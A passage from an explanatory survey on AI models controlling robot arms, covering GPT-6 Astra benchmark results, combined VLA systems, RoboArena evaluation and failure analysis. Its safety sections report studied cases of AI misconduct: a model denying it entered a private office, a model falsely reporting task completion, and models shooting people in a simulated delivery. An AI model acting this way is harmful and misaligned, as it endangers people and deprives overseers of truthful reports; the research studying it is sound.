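General-purpose AI models offer another way to tell whether a robot failed because it misunderstood the request or because it moved poorly. They interpret language and images better than VLAs do, but were not built around robot demonstrations. If such a model identifies the right object and then fumbles, better understanding of the request would not have helped. If it succeeds with simple movements where a VLA fails, the VLA probably chose the wrong place to move.

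Until recently this comparison was of little use, because general-purpose models hardly ever finished a task. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests by Anthropic on LIBERO's forty tasks, in which leading models completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, which it did impressively on the fifth attempt. Researchers began measuring its abilities within days of the release.

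### How a general-purpose model controls an arm

Since 2022, language models have helped to control robots mostly as planners, but Astra can choose the positions of the gripper itself.

In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, Astra receives an instruction (again, to put the bowl on the plate), three camera images, the gripper positions and the joint angles. It outputs a target, such as the right gripper open, pointing down and 10 centimetres above the bowl. Conventional software checks the target, works out the joint angles that reach it, plans a path and sends the arm 25 commands per second. If the software finds no path, it returns an error and the arm stays still. Otherwise, Astra receives new images and the measured distance between the gripper and the target. It then outputs the next target, up to 100 times per trial.

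The software contains no learned policy and no ready-made "grasp" command, so Astra must choose where to grasp and when to close the fingers. Astra gets no depth measurements and has to estimate distances from the images. The software also doesn't guarantee a collision-free path, so an invalid movement can come from a badly chosen target or from an obstacle.

Astra pauses for seconds or longer to choose one target, while $\pi_0$ computes a whole action chunk in a fraction of a second. During the pause, Astra can compare its last movement with the result and change its approach.

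### Results on RoboDojo

RoboDojo is a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each task, 2,100 trials in all, without training it further. Its average success rate was 22.48%, higher than any of the 40 policies on the public leaderboard on 10 September. By the time of Williams's article, three weeks later, Astra was no longer in first place.

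The tasks fall into five categories. The table shows success rates in percent for Astra, the two highest-ranked public policies (DM0.5 and GalaxeaVLA), and $\pi_{0.5}$.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50 | 10.95 | 12.83 | 8.17 |
| Precision | 4.00 | 16.75 | 20.42 | 5.50 |
| Long tasks | 8.25 | 19.50 | 32.25 | 14.67 |
| Memory | 38.67 | 47.44 | 7.33 | 4.56 |
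| Open-ended | 31.00 | 2.08 | 1.58 | 1.67 |
| Average | 22.48 | 19.34 | 14.88 | 6.91 |

Astra's lead depends on the open-ended tasks, which the public policies almost never complete. Over the other four categories, Astra averages 20.4% and DM0.5 averages 23.7%.

Individual tasks differ even more. The next table compares Astra's success rate with that of the best public policy on each task.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best public policy |
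|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 60.0 | 0.7 |
| Arrange the largest number | 60.0 | 4.7 |
| Solve an equation | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Stack blocks as described in words | 40.0 | 2.7 |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| Build a tower | 2.0 | 78.7 |
| Insert tubes | 0.0 | 59.3 |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4.0 | 42.0 |

In the mahjong task, the robot must respond to an opponent's tile with matching ones. Astra completed none of its 50 trials, though Zhang and colleagues show one in which it chose the right tile. In a tower trial, the arm knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. In both cases, Astra seems to have chosen the right action but failed to carry it out.

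Pushing a T-shaped block doesn't fit the pattern, since the task involves no difficult language. A likely reason for Astra's success is that it can correct a bad push with a better one, whereas a toppled tower usually ends the attempt. As the horizon barrier implies, clumsiness matters much less when the robot can still achieve the goal after a mistake.

The comparison with the public policies isn't entirely even. Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, taken from the benchmark's documentation, and Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the other policies with that text. But the description and the software alone can't explain Astra's success, because OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had both and succeeded in only 0.88% of trials.

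The failures don't all come from the choice of movement, either. Zhang and colleagues caution that their trials don't distinguish failures caused by missing physical knowledge from those caused by limits of perception or of the control software. If Astra misjudges a tube's distance by a centimetre, it will miss the hole even if it interprets the task correctly and moves exactly to its target position.

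### Easy requests that need difficult movements

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-GeoMotion, a benchmark that provides a clearer test by keeping requests easy to interpret and making the movements harder. It uses LIBERO's objects, but its tasks require exact alignment, moving and rotating at the same time, and some foresight about how a movement will affect the surroundings. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of trials. With the same tools, it had succeeded in 76.0% of trials on RoboTwin 2.0, an established benchmark, and in 26.92% on RoboDojo.

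Two tasks on a real arm show a similar contrast. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？*, reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Both requests are easy to understand, but the puzzle piece has to line up almost exactly, whereas the block can be a few centimetres off and still land in the bowl.

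In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a small pilot of Astra on a real two-armed robot. They used the easiest of their 16 tasks, putting a square on a peg, and the hardest, sorting items into containers. Astra attempted each task five times with demonstrations to consult and five times without. It got the square onto the peg once in each set of five. It never finished the sorting, and made only 4.4% of the possible progress on it.

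According to Macesanu and colleagues, Astra always identified the relevant objects and what to do with them. When the square knocked the peg out of position, Astra reached further and continued. It had difficulty choosing a grasp suited to an object's shape and adjusting heights and distances to avoid collisions, weaknesses they describe as "physical". Twenty attempts are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but Astra always found the right objects, unlike the VLAs that returned to a remembered place in LIBERO.

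Zhou and colleagues' own trials on real robots are consistent with this. Astra reliably completed basic pick-and-place tasks, but its overall success rate was 40%, and it failed every attempt at some of the constrained tasks. The recurring problems were unsafe grasps, movements the arm could not carry out, and poor alignment.

### Combining Astra with a VLA

Combining Astra with $\pi_{0.5}$ should work better than using either alone if Astra interprets requests correctly but moves badly, and $\pi_{0.5}$ moves well but often towards the wrong thing. The Galbot Team (2026) tested this on ten RoboDojo tasks, with five trials each, in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*.

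In the combined system, $\pi_{0.5}$ proposes a chunk of 50 movements. Astra reviews the proposal and either lets the robot execute the first 1 to 15 movements or replaces them with its own short correction. This process repeats until the task is complete or the trial ends.

The combination of Astra and $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 24 of 50 trials (48%), while Astra alone succeeded in 13 (26%). The success rate for $\pi_{0.5}$ alone was 15.67%, which was calculated from published results on the same mix of tasks. About 86% of the combined system's movements came from $\pi_{0.5}$ and 14% from Astra.

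The team also reports scores from 0 to 100, with credit for partial progress. On tower building, Astra alone scored 12, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 38 and the combination 64, so the VLA's skill at movement clearly helped. On sorting objects according to a verbal description, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored less than 1, Astra alone 60 and the combination 38. The VLA contributed little to this task, and its proposals may have lowered the combination's score.

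Astra supplies understanding and $\pi_{0.5}$ supplies movement, but some of the gain comes from a third ability, Astra's tracking of what has happened. In a separate test with simulated robot hands, Astra's most common interventions dealt with missed grasps, dropped objects and failed placements. These interventions correct the results of poor movement rather than a misread instruction. A VLA that outputs one chunk after another may not detect that a grasp failed, and Astra can help by checking the result and trying again.

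Astra can also misjudge whether it has completed a task. In one trial, it reported placing an egg upright when the egg was lying on its side.

#### Simpler movements on RoboLab

The ranking reverses on RoboLab, a simulated single-arm benchmark that provides no training demonstrations for its tasks. The Galbot Team chose ten tasks, mostly picking up a described object and putting it somewhere, and ran each system five times on each task. Astra on its own succeeded in 49 of 50 trials (98%), the combination in 46 (92%) and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 18 (36%).

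Astra can do these tasks with a few chosen positions, so they don't demand exceptional dexterity. Most of $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures must therefore come from selecting or locating the target, or from producing an ordinary reach in an unfamiliar setting. The success rates don't distinguish between these causes. The policy learned from real-robot data, so the simulator's images may also have contributed.

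The 98% applies to this selection of tasks. On RoboLab as a whole, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes Astra's success as moderate.

The balance between the two kinds of error depends on the type of model and the task. Astra mostly makes physical errors, through imprecise positions, poor grasps and collisions. VLAs fail more often when the request or scene is unfamiliar, and do relatively well at movements they were trained on. No study has yet classified every failure of both kinds of system on the same trials, so the overall percentage of failures due to each cause is unknown.

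### More attempts and more time

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports a far higher success rate on RoboDojo, 81.9%. Two changes to the test made this possible.

First, Astra used the benchmark's training demonstrations to prepare a package of notes, reference movements, images and small programs for each task, which it could consult during the trials. Its network did not change. On another benchmark, SIMPLE, such packages raised success on four tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. Zhang and colleagues had found no overall benefit from giving Astra a single example of each task.

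Second, the researchers allowed up to ten times the usual number of movement steps. This roughly tripled the success rate on RoboDojo, with the largest gains on tasks requiring precision. About three-quarters of the trials that were unfinished at the usual limit ended in success, so in many of them Astra was working on the right task and could correct its errors but needed more attempts than the benchmark allows. Some trials still failed with the extra steps. Astra often had trouble checking whether an action had worked, identifying which condition it had not yet met, or recovering from damage it could not undo.

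A real robot cannot use extra attempts so freely, because each one can break an object, strain a joint or injure somebody. Unsafe movements damaged equipment in Zhang and colleagues' real-robot tests. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also covers tests on eight real robot set-ups, where safety, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time prevented the researchers from running longer trials to raise the success rate. Demonstrations for Astra to study were also expensive to collect.

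#### What a paused simulation hides

When the Galbot Team tried to make Astra control a walking robot in simulation, the simulator paused during each call to the model. A run with 30 seconds of movement needed 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, so the robot spent about 2 hours and 46 minutes frozen mid-step. A real robot would have fallen over before the second reply. Even with the pauses, none of the five attempts reached the goal.

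On a conveyor belt moving at 10 centimetres per second, an object would travel four metres during one such call, so the target position would be useless by the time the model returned it. A success rate from a paused simulation therefore doesn't carry over to tasks with moving objects, liquids or people. It is more informative for tasks with stationary objects, such as a bowl on a table. In those tasks the delay mainly makes the robot slow, although other differences between simulation and reality remain.

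*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* presents a prototype benchmark in which the world keeps moving while the model pauses. Some of Astra's observations were out of date before the robot acted on them. Astra also lost track of side effects, such as a refrigerator it had left open.

The computation is also expensive. In the RoboDojo comparison, the Galbot Team used 1.132 billion tokens for 50 trials with Astra alone and 624.8 million for 50 trials with Astra and $\pi_{0.5}$ combined. Most tokens in such trials are repeated input, which is cheap, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* estimates a price of about one dollar per million tokens. At that rate, a trial would cost roughly 23 dollars with Astra alone and 12 dollars with both models.

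Roboticists disagree about whether this obstacle is temporary. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton pointed to Astra's slowness and poor reactions to sudden changes. Williams adds that Astra is too large to run on board a robot, so a robot would probably still need a small local model in case the connection failed.

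#### GPT-6.2 Astra

General-purpose models are quickly getting better at controlling robots' movements. Ember-0, a test by the robotics infrastructure company XDOF, has 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, with 30 trials per task. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, averaged 41.2% on Ember-0, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the T-shirt in 143 earlier trials.

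The tests used real robots, so the surroundings did not pause between movements as they can in a simulator. GPT-6.2 Astra still failed in more than half of the trials, but XDOF expects models to saturate the benchmark soon. The September results on precision and soft objects therefore come from an early stage of a fast-changing technology.

### Safe in text, unsafe in control of a robot

Anthropic's study of its own models contradicts the idea, which Astra's results might suggest, that general-purpose models understand a situation well enough and need only better physical control. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, each presented both as a written hypothetical and as a simulation in which the model controlled a robot.

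The models nearly always gave helpful, honest and harmless answers when tested in writing, but did much worse when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and later denied it, despite knowing or suspecting it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the models' failure to understand their surroundings. A written hypothetical states the important facts. If the text mentions a toddler and a knife, the model only has to judge whether to hand the knife to the toddler. When controlling a robot, the model has to extract those facts from images and keep track of them while the robot moves.

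The contrast between the two forms supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Controlling a robot also involves a long series of small decisions, and a model may recognise a risk but fail to account for it in later decisions. A third version could help, in which the model controls the same robot but gets an accurate written description of each scene. If the unsafe actions disappeared, perception would be the cause, but if they remained, the cause would be how the model acts over many steps.

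#### Mistaken and dishonest reports

Fable 5.1 may have entered the office because it misread a sign or lost track of which room it was in. Such errors in perception cannot fully explain the denials, because in all 62 cases the model knew or suspected what had happened.

If a robot takes a wrong turn into the office and never realises where it is, it might report that it stayed out, which would be false but sincere. If the model suspects that it went in, it could say so, and a flat denial would hide its doubt. If it knows that it went in, a denial is dishonest. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' headline figure combines suspicion and knowledge, so it doesn't show how many of the 62 denials contradicted something the model was sure of.

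Better cameras or a labelled map might keep the robot out of the office, but they wouldn't make the model report its mistakes. A user who wants to know where the robot has been needs a record that doesn't depend on the model's account, such as a log of the robot's positions.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, and they warn that the rates don't reflect how often such failures would happen in the real world. The study does show that a model can behave much less safely with a robot than its good answers to written questions suggest.

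#### Bad decisions about what the model sees

A model can also interpret a scene correctly and still make a harmful choice. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave five models control of a simulated delivery robot with several tools, including a gun, and asked them only to deliver a package. The danger came entirely from the model's choices during the delivery, unlike in RoboHarm, which Popular AI described, where the instructions themselves were hazardous.

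In a simulation where a protester blocked a warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Neither clumsy movement nor a failure to notice the person explains these shootings. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anybody in the same simulation.

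## Trials on real robots and reports from deployment

Someone has to reset the scene after every trial on a physical robot, whereas a simulator can restart it thousands of times. Researchers therefore usually judge a policy on only 20 to 30 real trials, as Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) observe in *AnyRank*. If a policy succeeds in about half of 25 trials, its true success rate could be from about 30% to 70%.

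### RoboArena

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, got around this limit by sharing the work among seven universities. All used the same type of robot arm, with a two-finger gripper, a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the table. The seven policies had learned to control this arm from DROID, a public dataset of demonstrations, and received no further training for the test scenes.

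For each comparison, a server picks two policies at random and hides their names from the evaluator. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction, and runs one policy after the other from nearly the same starting arrangement. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice. The universities made 612 such comparisons. Evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 episodes.

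A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and assumes that

$$\Pr[A \text{ beats } B]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

Under the model, a policy whose ability is 1 higher than another's should win about 73% of their comparisons. The model assumes the same conditions for every comparison, although a task that is far too hard for both policies reveals little about either. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for task difficulty. Their ranking matched the one based on all 4,284 episodes more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This check somewhat favoured RoboArena, because the full set of episodes used the same tasks as its comparisons between policies.

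The table shows average progress, in percent, from Badithela and colleagues' reanalysis of RoboArena data. The five "PG" policies build directly on PaliGemma, the starting point of the $\pi$ models.

| Policy | How it generates movement | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$-FAST | Compressed action tokens | 45.9 |
| PG-FAST | Compressed action tokens | 43.0 |
| PG-FAST-Spec | Compressed action tokens | 42.8 |
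| PG-FSQ | Compressed action tokens | 41.9 |
| PG-Diff | Flow matching | 40.3 |
| $\pi_0$ | Flow matching | 35.0 |
| PG-Bin | One bin per number | 5.1 |

Atreya and colleagues found that even the best policy completed, on average, less than half of a task. The policies coped with varied viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds. They were most reliable at picking up, pushing and knocking over objects, and had more trouble with tools, cloth and multi-step instructions.

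Atreya and colleagues also report that policies with token heads followed precise instructions better than those with flow matching. The average scores only partly support this. After about 5,100 trials, Badithela and colleagues could not distinguish the top five policies from one another with 90% confidence, and one of the five, PG-Diff, uses flow matching. The choice of action head therefore can't be the only reason for $\pi_0$'s lower score.

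#### Disputes over the leaderboard

RoboArena later became a public leaderboard that accepts new policies, and small differences between policies began to matter to the teams submitting them. The leaderboard's formula ranked PG-FSQ second among the original seven policies with 2,450 trials, but ranked PG-Diff second with 5,106. Badithela and colleagues propose a method that leaves policies tied until there is enough evidence to rank one above another.

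In June 2026, one of RoboArena's maintainers announced that they had seen evidence of manipulation and had taken steps against it (Pertsch, 2026, *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often didn't complete their assigned comparisons. This can distort a ranking if evaluators abandon comparisons more often when a particular policy is losing. The leaderboard now marks entries with few trials.

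### The physical forms of a mistake

The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, which also took part in RoboArena, ran more than 300 trials of $\pi_0$-FAST in a kitchen. The lab's report, *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025), gives average progress of 42.3%. The researchers improvised the tasks and call the result a "vibe check" rather than a benchmark. They worked outside Physical Intelligence, the company behind the model, but had contact with it. A poster on the same trials by Wang, Leonard and colleagues, *Evaluating pi0 in the Wild*, describes the lab as an early tester of the model.

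The two projects document several ways in which a robot can depart from what the user wanted:

- Wrong object: told to pour water into a pot, $\pi_0$-FAST picked up the pot instead of the water bottle. It succeeded in 20% of trials.
- Wrong place: two policies had to put a cloth on a screwdriver. Both missed, and one left the cloth near a banana.
- Stopping early: told to open a drawer, $\pi_0$-FAST took hold of the handle and froze.
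- Carrying on: after putting a cup on the table, one policy kept grabbing it again. The other policy in that comparison returned to its starting pose.
- Too much force: told to touch a person's index finger, $\pi_0$-FAST found the right finger but pressed too hard.

A rule that checks only whether the requested result occurred would count both the cup and the finger as successes. Human preferences reflect faults that a success rate misses. In 11% of RoboArena's comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores. For example, two policies closed a drawer equally far, but one went off towards some plastic food halfway through.

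Collisions were common too. When $\pi_0$-FAST had to take a cup from under a coffee machine, the arm hit the top of the machine. It also failed to lift a bottle high enough to clear the rim of a bowl and pushed the bowl instead. Adding "raise the bottle high enough" to the instruction didn't help. GRASP Lab attributes the collisions to the policy working from ordinary colour images, which don't give it accurate distances.

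Atreya and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o3, summarise the evaluators' notes on $\pi_0$-FAST. The summary lists freezing after a first error, holding on to an object at its destination, and moving when told to do "absolutely nothing". The researchers checked the summary's comparisons with other policies and found that most agreed with the win rates. That check doesn't cover the individual failures, so the list is weaker evidence than the evaluators' own words.

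#### Why a policy freezes or loses count

GRASP Lab attributed $\pi_0$-FAST's freezing at the drawer to the demonstrations it was trained on. In most images of a gripper on a handle, the arm is holding still. The policy outputs its most likely action, so it holds still too. The next image then looks the same, and because the policy has no memory of earlier images, it outputs the same action again. Staff at Physical Intelligence suggested letting the policy sometimes output a less likely action, which could start the pull.

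The robot also froze sometimes because the policy had generated a string of tokens that the software could not convert into a movement, so the software kept the arm still. It usually recovered at the next attempt. Unfamiliar words made the robot stop or wander too. With a toy toilet, the command "close the toilet" failed every time, while "close the white lid of the toilet" always worked.

A lack of memory also makes counting hard, because a button looks the same after the second press as after the first. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine policies on a cheap robot arm inside a photographer's light box. One task was to press a button a given number of times. The best policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded in 27% of trials when the requested number of presses had appeared in training, and no policy exceeded 7% when it had not.

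$\pi_0$-FAST picked up marker pens when GRASP Lab also tried random letters as an instruction. Pens make up about a sixth of the objects in DROID, a dataset used to train the model. The simulated policies that Jang and colleagues tested also did something familiar when given no task.

### How common is each kind of failure?

Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, classified each failure by the first error that led to it. They used a two-armed robot and four tasks: cleaning a dish, putting a sponge into a pot, unzipping a laptop bag and folding a pair of shorts. They fine-tuned three VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, $\pi_0$ and RDT-1B). They also trained ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions, from scratch.

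The table shows average success rates in percent. The researchers say each underlying rate comes from 50 trials, but 50 trials can't produce some of those rates, such as 87%, so the figures are best read as approximate.

| Model | Familiar objects and positions | Familiar objects, new positions | Unfamiliar objects, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 72.3 | 66.8 | 58.5 |
| ACT | 48.3 | 17.8 | 5.5 |
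| RDT-1B | 13.5 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

Moving the objects affected $\pi_0$ much less than in LIBERO-PRO, where the same model failed every time once an object was far enough from its usual place. The demonstrations probably explain part of the difference, since Zhang, Qi and Zheng deliberately varied where the objects started. They can't explain all of it, because ACT learned from the same demonstrations and lost 30 points.

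OpenVLA-OFT scores slightly higher than $\pi_0$ on LIBERO but did far worse here. However, the researchers fine-tuned $\pi_0$ separately for each task and trained OpenVLA-OFT on all four together.

They then classified 180 failures, some of them from a separate simulation:

| First error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned grasp | 32% | The fingers close on the bag's fabric instead of the zipper tab |
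| Badly timed or misplaced release | 18% | The sponge lands on the rim of the pot |
| Drift during a long task | 15% | After an imperfect first fold, the gripper loses track of the shorts |
| Instruction not followed | 10% | Told to put the sponge in the pot, the robot starts cleaning the dish |

Most of the remaining failures fall under perception (9%), timing within the policy (6%) and links between words and objects (6%). Zhang, Qi and Zheng conclude that most failures come from imprecise or badly timed movement rather than misunderstanding the request. Results from OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B support this, since the gripper reached roughly the right place about 80% of the time. In the sponge task, it often missed by less than a centimetre.

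The 10% for instructions is probably too low for robots that know many tasks. ACT takes no instructions, and each copy of $\pi_0$ had been fine-tuned for only one of the real tasks, so neither was likely to start a different task by mistake. The sample of 180 failures is also incomplete. Each success rate comes from 50 trials, which works out to about 500 failures in the familiar conditions alone, and the researchers don't explain how they arrived at 180.

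The instruction can also cause a misaligned grasp. In the simulation, $\pi_0$ picked up a blue cube about 75% of the time when told to do just that, but only about 35% of the time when told to put the blue cube on the red one. The cube was no harder to grasp in the second case, so the longer instruction probably caused the extra misses.

In the simulation, with the cubes in their usual positions, $\pi_0$ picked up a cube of the requested colour in 60% to 80% of trials, but never placed it precisely enough to complete a stack. The upper cube slid off or toppled when the gripper let go.

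### Lighting, cameras, clutter and new objects

Huang and colleagues built the light box to keep conditions constant. To test how much those conditions mattered, they either turned off the lights in the box, leaving only dim light from the room, or moved the wrist camera 2 centimetres to the left. The table shows the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ in percent, with 15 trials for each figure.

| Task | Standard conditions | Box lights off | Wrist camera moved 2 cm |
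|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 100 | 73 | 40 |
| Put all blocks into a box | 47 | 13 | 0 |
| Press a button a given number of times | 27 | 7 | 7 |

In LIBERO-Plus, changed lighting barely affected $\pi_{0.5}$. Switching off the lights is a harsher change than altering their colour or direction because it leaves less detail in the image. Real light can also hide the property that identifies an object. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) reports tests under blue, red, pink, green and warm-white lamps, where performance fell most on tasks that required finding particular blocks.

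#### The wrist camera

A policy uses the wrist camera to judge where its fingers are relative to an object, so moving the camera by 2 centimetres can cause a grasping error of similar size. Narrow fine-tuning may have made $\pi_{0.5}$ more sensitive to such shifts, since all 500 of Huang and colleagues' demonstrations used the same camera position. But *RoboLab* (2026), which describes a simulated benchmark without training demonstrations, also found policies highly sensitive to the wrist camera's position.

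GRASP Lab's trials gave similar results. $\pi_0$-FAST tolerated a different position for the side camera. When the researchers covered that camera partway through a task, the policy still succeeded in two of four trials. When they covered the wrist camera throughout, it froze in all four. This is consistent with Fei and colleagues' blackout test in simulation. One likely reason that covering the wrist camera did more harm is that the side cameras in DROID stood in many different places, while the wrist camera was always fixed to the same part of the arm.

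#### Clutter and unfamiliar objects

Added objects did more harm on a real table than in most of the simulations. *StageCraft* (2026) describes a system that recognises unnecessary objects and has the robot put them out of sight before starting the task. With one to five added objects on the table, removing them this way raised success by an average of 40 percentage points. In LIBERO-Plus, extra objects alone had only a small effect on half of the policies. The real tests included objects that obstructed the arm as well as distracting ones, which may account for much of the difference.

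New colours and shapes had less consistent effects. Huang and colleagues changed eight of their ten tasks, for example by asking for a green bowl on a yellow coaster instead of a red bowl on a purple one. On these eight tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate fell from 56% to 39%, while MolmoAct2's rose from 40% to 47%. Some of the changes also required the robot to repeat an action a different number of times, so the drop for $\pi_{0.5}$ isn't entirely due to appearance.

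These results don't seem to depend on one laboratory. Someone with no experience of the benchmark built a second copy at another site, and average success for the four policies tested on both copies differed by at most three percentage points.

### Do simulated rankings match real ones?

Several groups have compared simulated scores with RoboArena's. A rank correlation of 1 means both tests put the policies in the same order. A Pearson correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores also fall on a rising straight line when plotted against each other.

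*RoboLab* compared four policies' results in simulation with their RoboArena scores on real robots and found a rank correlation of 1.00 but an ordinary correlation of 0.68. A random ordering of four policies would match RoboArena's one time in 24, so the matching order is encouraging but not decisive. NVIDIA's current leaderboard for the benchmark shows that simulation can rank policies correctly but get the gaps between them wrong. In simulation, $\pi_0$-FAST succeeds in 15.5% of trials, $\pi_0$ in 5.0% and the PaliGemma policy with bins in 3.4%. On real robots, $\pi_0$ was much closer to $\pi_0$-FAST than to the policy with bins. Some of this difference may be because RoboArena's scores give credit for partial progress.

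*PolaRiS* (2025) rebuilds real places as simulated scenes. Its scores closely followed real performance and agreed with RoboArena's ranking, though the paper doesn't present it as a full substitute for real trials. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) includes a small check of individual behaviour, in which three policies had to put a carrot on a plate in matching real and simulated scenes. Two succeeded in both, and the third, Octo, repeatedly failed to grasp the carrot in both.

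#### Learned simulators

A learned simulator is a network that generates the images a camera would see after each movement. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested one such simulator on eight policies and found a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena's leaderboard. But Badithela and colleagues used a different learned simulator and found a correlation of only 0.05 for six of RoboArena's original seven policies.

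The six exclude PG-Bin, which matters a great deal because one very bad policy can make almost any simulator look accurate. Suppose a simulator gives the first six policies in the RoboArena table the same score and gives PG-Bin a lower one. Its scores would have a correlation of about 0.97 with the real averages for all seven, even though they don't distinguish between the first six.

This doesn't explain away the result in *RoboWorld*, because a rank correlation of 0.970 requires nearly the whole order to be right. Badithela and colleagues also got a much better correlation, 0.89, on a towel-folding task after training their simulator on recordings from the robot. A learned simulator seems to need checking for each new use.

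Even an accurate ranking doesn't show that policies fail for the same reasons in simulation and on real robots. Sedlacek and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing pairs of real and simulated trials under the same changes. Zhang, Qi and Zheng saw misaligned grasps and bad releases in both their real trials and simulation. But their simulation had no soft objects, depth-sensor noise or changing reflections, so it could reproduce only some of the causes.

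### Robots at work

People who buy robots care less about rankings than about how often the robots fail on the job. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reports that AI-powered robots still struggle with many simple tasks, from untangling cables to chopping vegetables. Judging a particular robot's reliability requires knowing how many attempts it made, under what conditions, and what happened when it failed.

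Videos are the least informative record of how well a policy performs. GRASP Lab published six clips in which $\pi_0$-FAST poured water, opened a drawer and handed a toy to a programmer. The researchers labelled the clips as cherry-picked and published the policy's average progress of 42.3% alongside them. A viewer who saw only the clips could not have distinguished this policy from one that nearly always succeeds.

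A total without the number of attempts has the same problem. If a robot has sorted 100,000 parcels, its failure rate is about 1% if that took 101,000 attempts and 33% if it took 150,000. Hours of operation are also hard to interpret. Suppose a robot works for ten hours without a failure. If it makes one attempt per minute, the record is good evidence that it fails less than 0.5% of the time. If each attempt takes an hour, the same record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

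A robot's human supervisors may intervene rarely because it rarely fails, or because they step in only after serious failures. They may have to help a frozen arm that has caused no damage, yet not notice when an arm puts the wrong item in a box, so they don't intervene. Intervention rates from two companies are therefore comparable only if both define an intervention the same way and check the finished work.

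Remote control also makes the record harder to interpret. In RoboArena and in Huang and colleagues' tests, people steered the arms by hand only when recording demonstrations, and the policies acted on their own during the trials. A commercial robot, however, can switch between a policy and a remote operator during one job. If the operator takes over whenever a laundry-folding policy hesitates, the laundry still gets folded, but the success rate reflects the person and the policy together. Separating their contributions would require a log of who was in control at each moment.

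Safety records also depend on which robots are allowed to operate. Before a new policy joins RoboArena, a trained evaluator runs it in a test area, ready to intervene if it might damage the robot. Policies that fail this check never reach the other universities, so RoboArena's episodes probably contain fewer dangerous movements than an unscreened set would. Testing robots before delivery has the same effect on a company's field record. A low number of accidents therefore partly reflects the screening and supervision, and may not carry over to a workplace that has neither.

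## Experiments with remedies: changes in training and failure detectors

A remedy can also test an explanation. If a policy fails because its training lacked something, adding it should reduce that failure and leave unrelated ones mostly unchanged. Training on altered LIBERO scenes was consistent with this. The new data included changed cameras but not changed starting poses, and the training helped much more with changed cameras. Counterfactual Action Guidance and Pathway-Separated Guidance correct a policy after training, whereas the remedies below change the training or monitor the robot for signs of failure.

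### Breaking the link between scene and task

Large robot datasets usually combine recordings from many groups, each with its own robot, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that this structure leads policies to learn scene shortcuts. In Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings, they found little variety within each group's data and little overlap between groups. They also told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of it. All three instead performed a task found only in another part, picking up a Coke can.

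Suppose two laboratories contribute equal amounts of data and share no camera positions or tasks. Within each laboratory, the camera position is independent of the task. Let $C$ be the total entropy, in bits, of the camera positions and tasks within the two laboratories. Xing and colleagues measure how strongly camera position and task are linked on a scale from 0 to 1, and find

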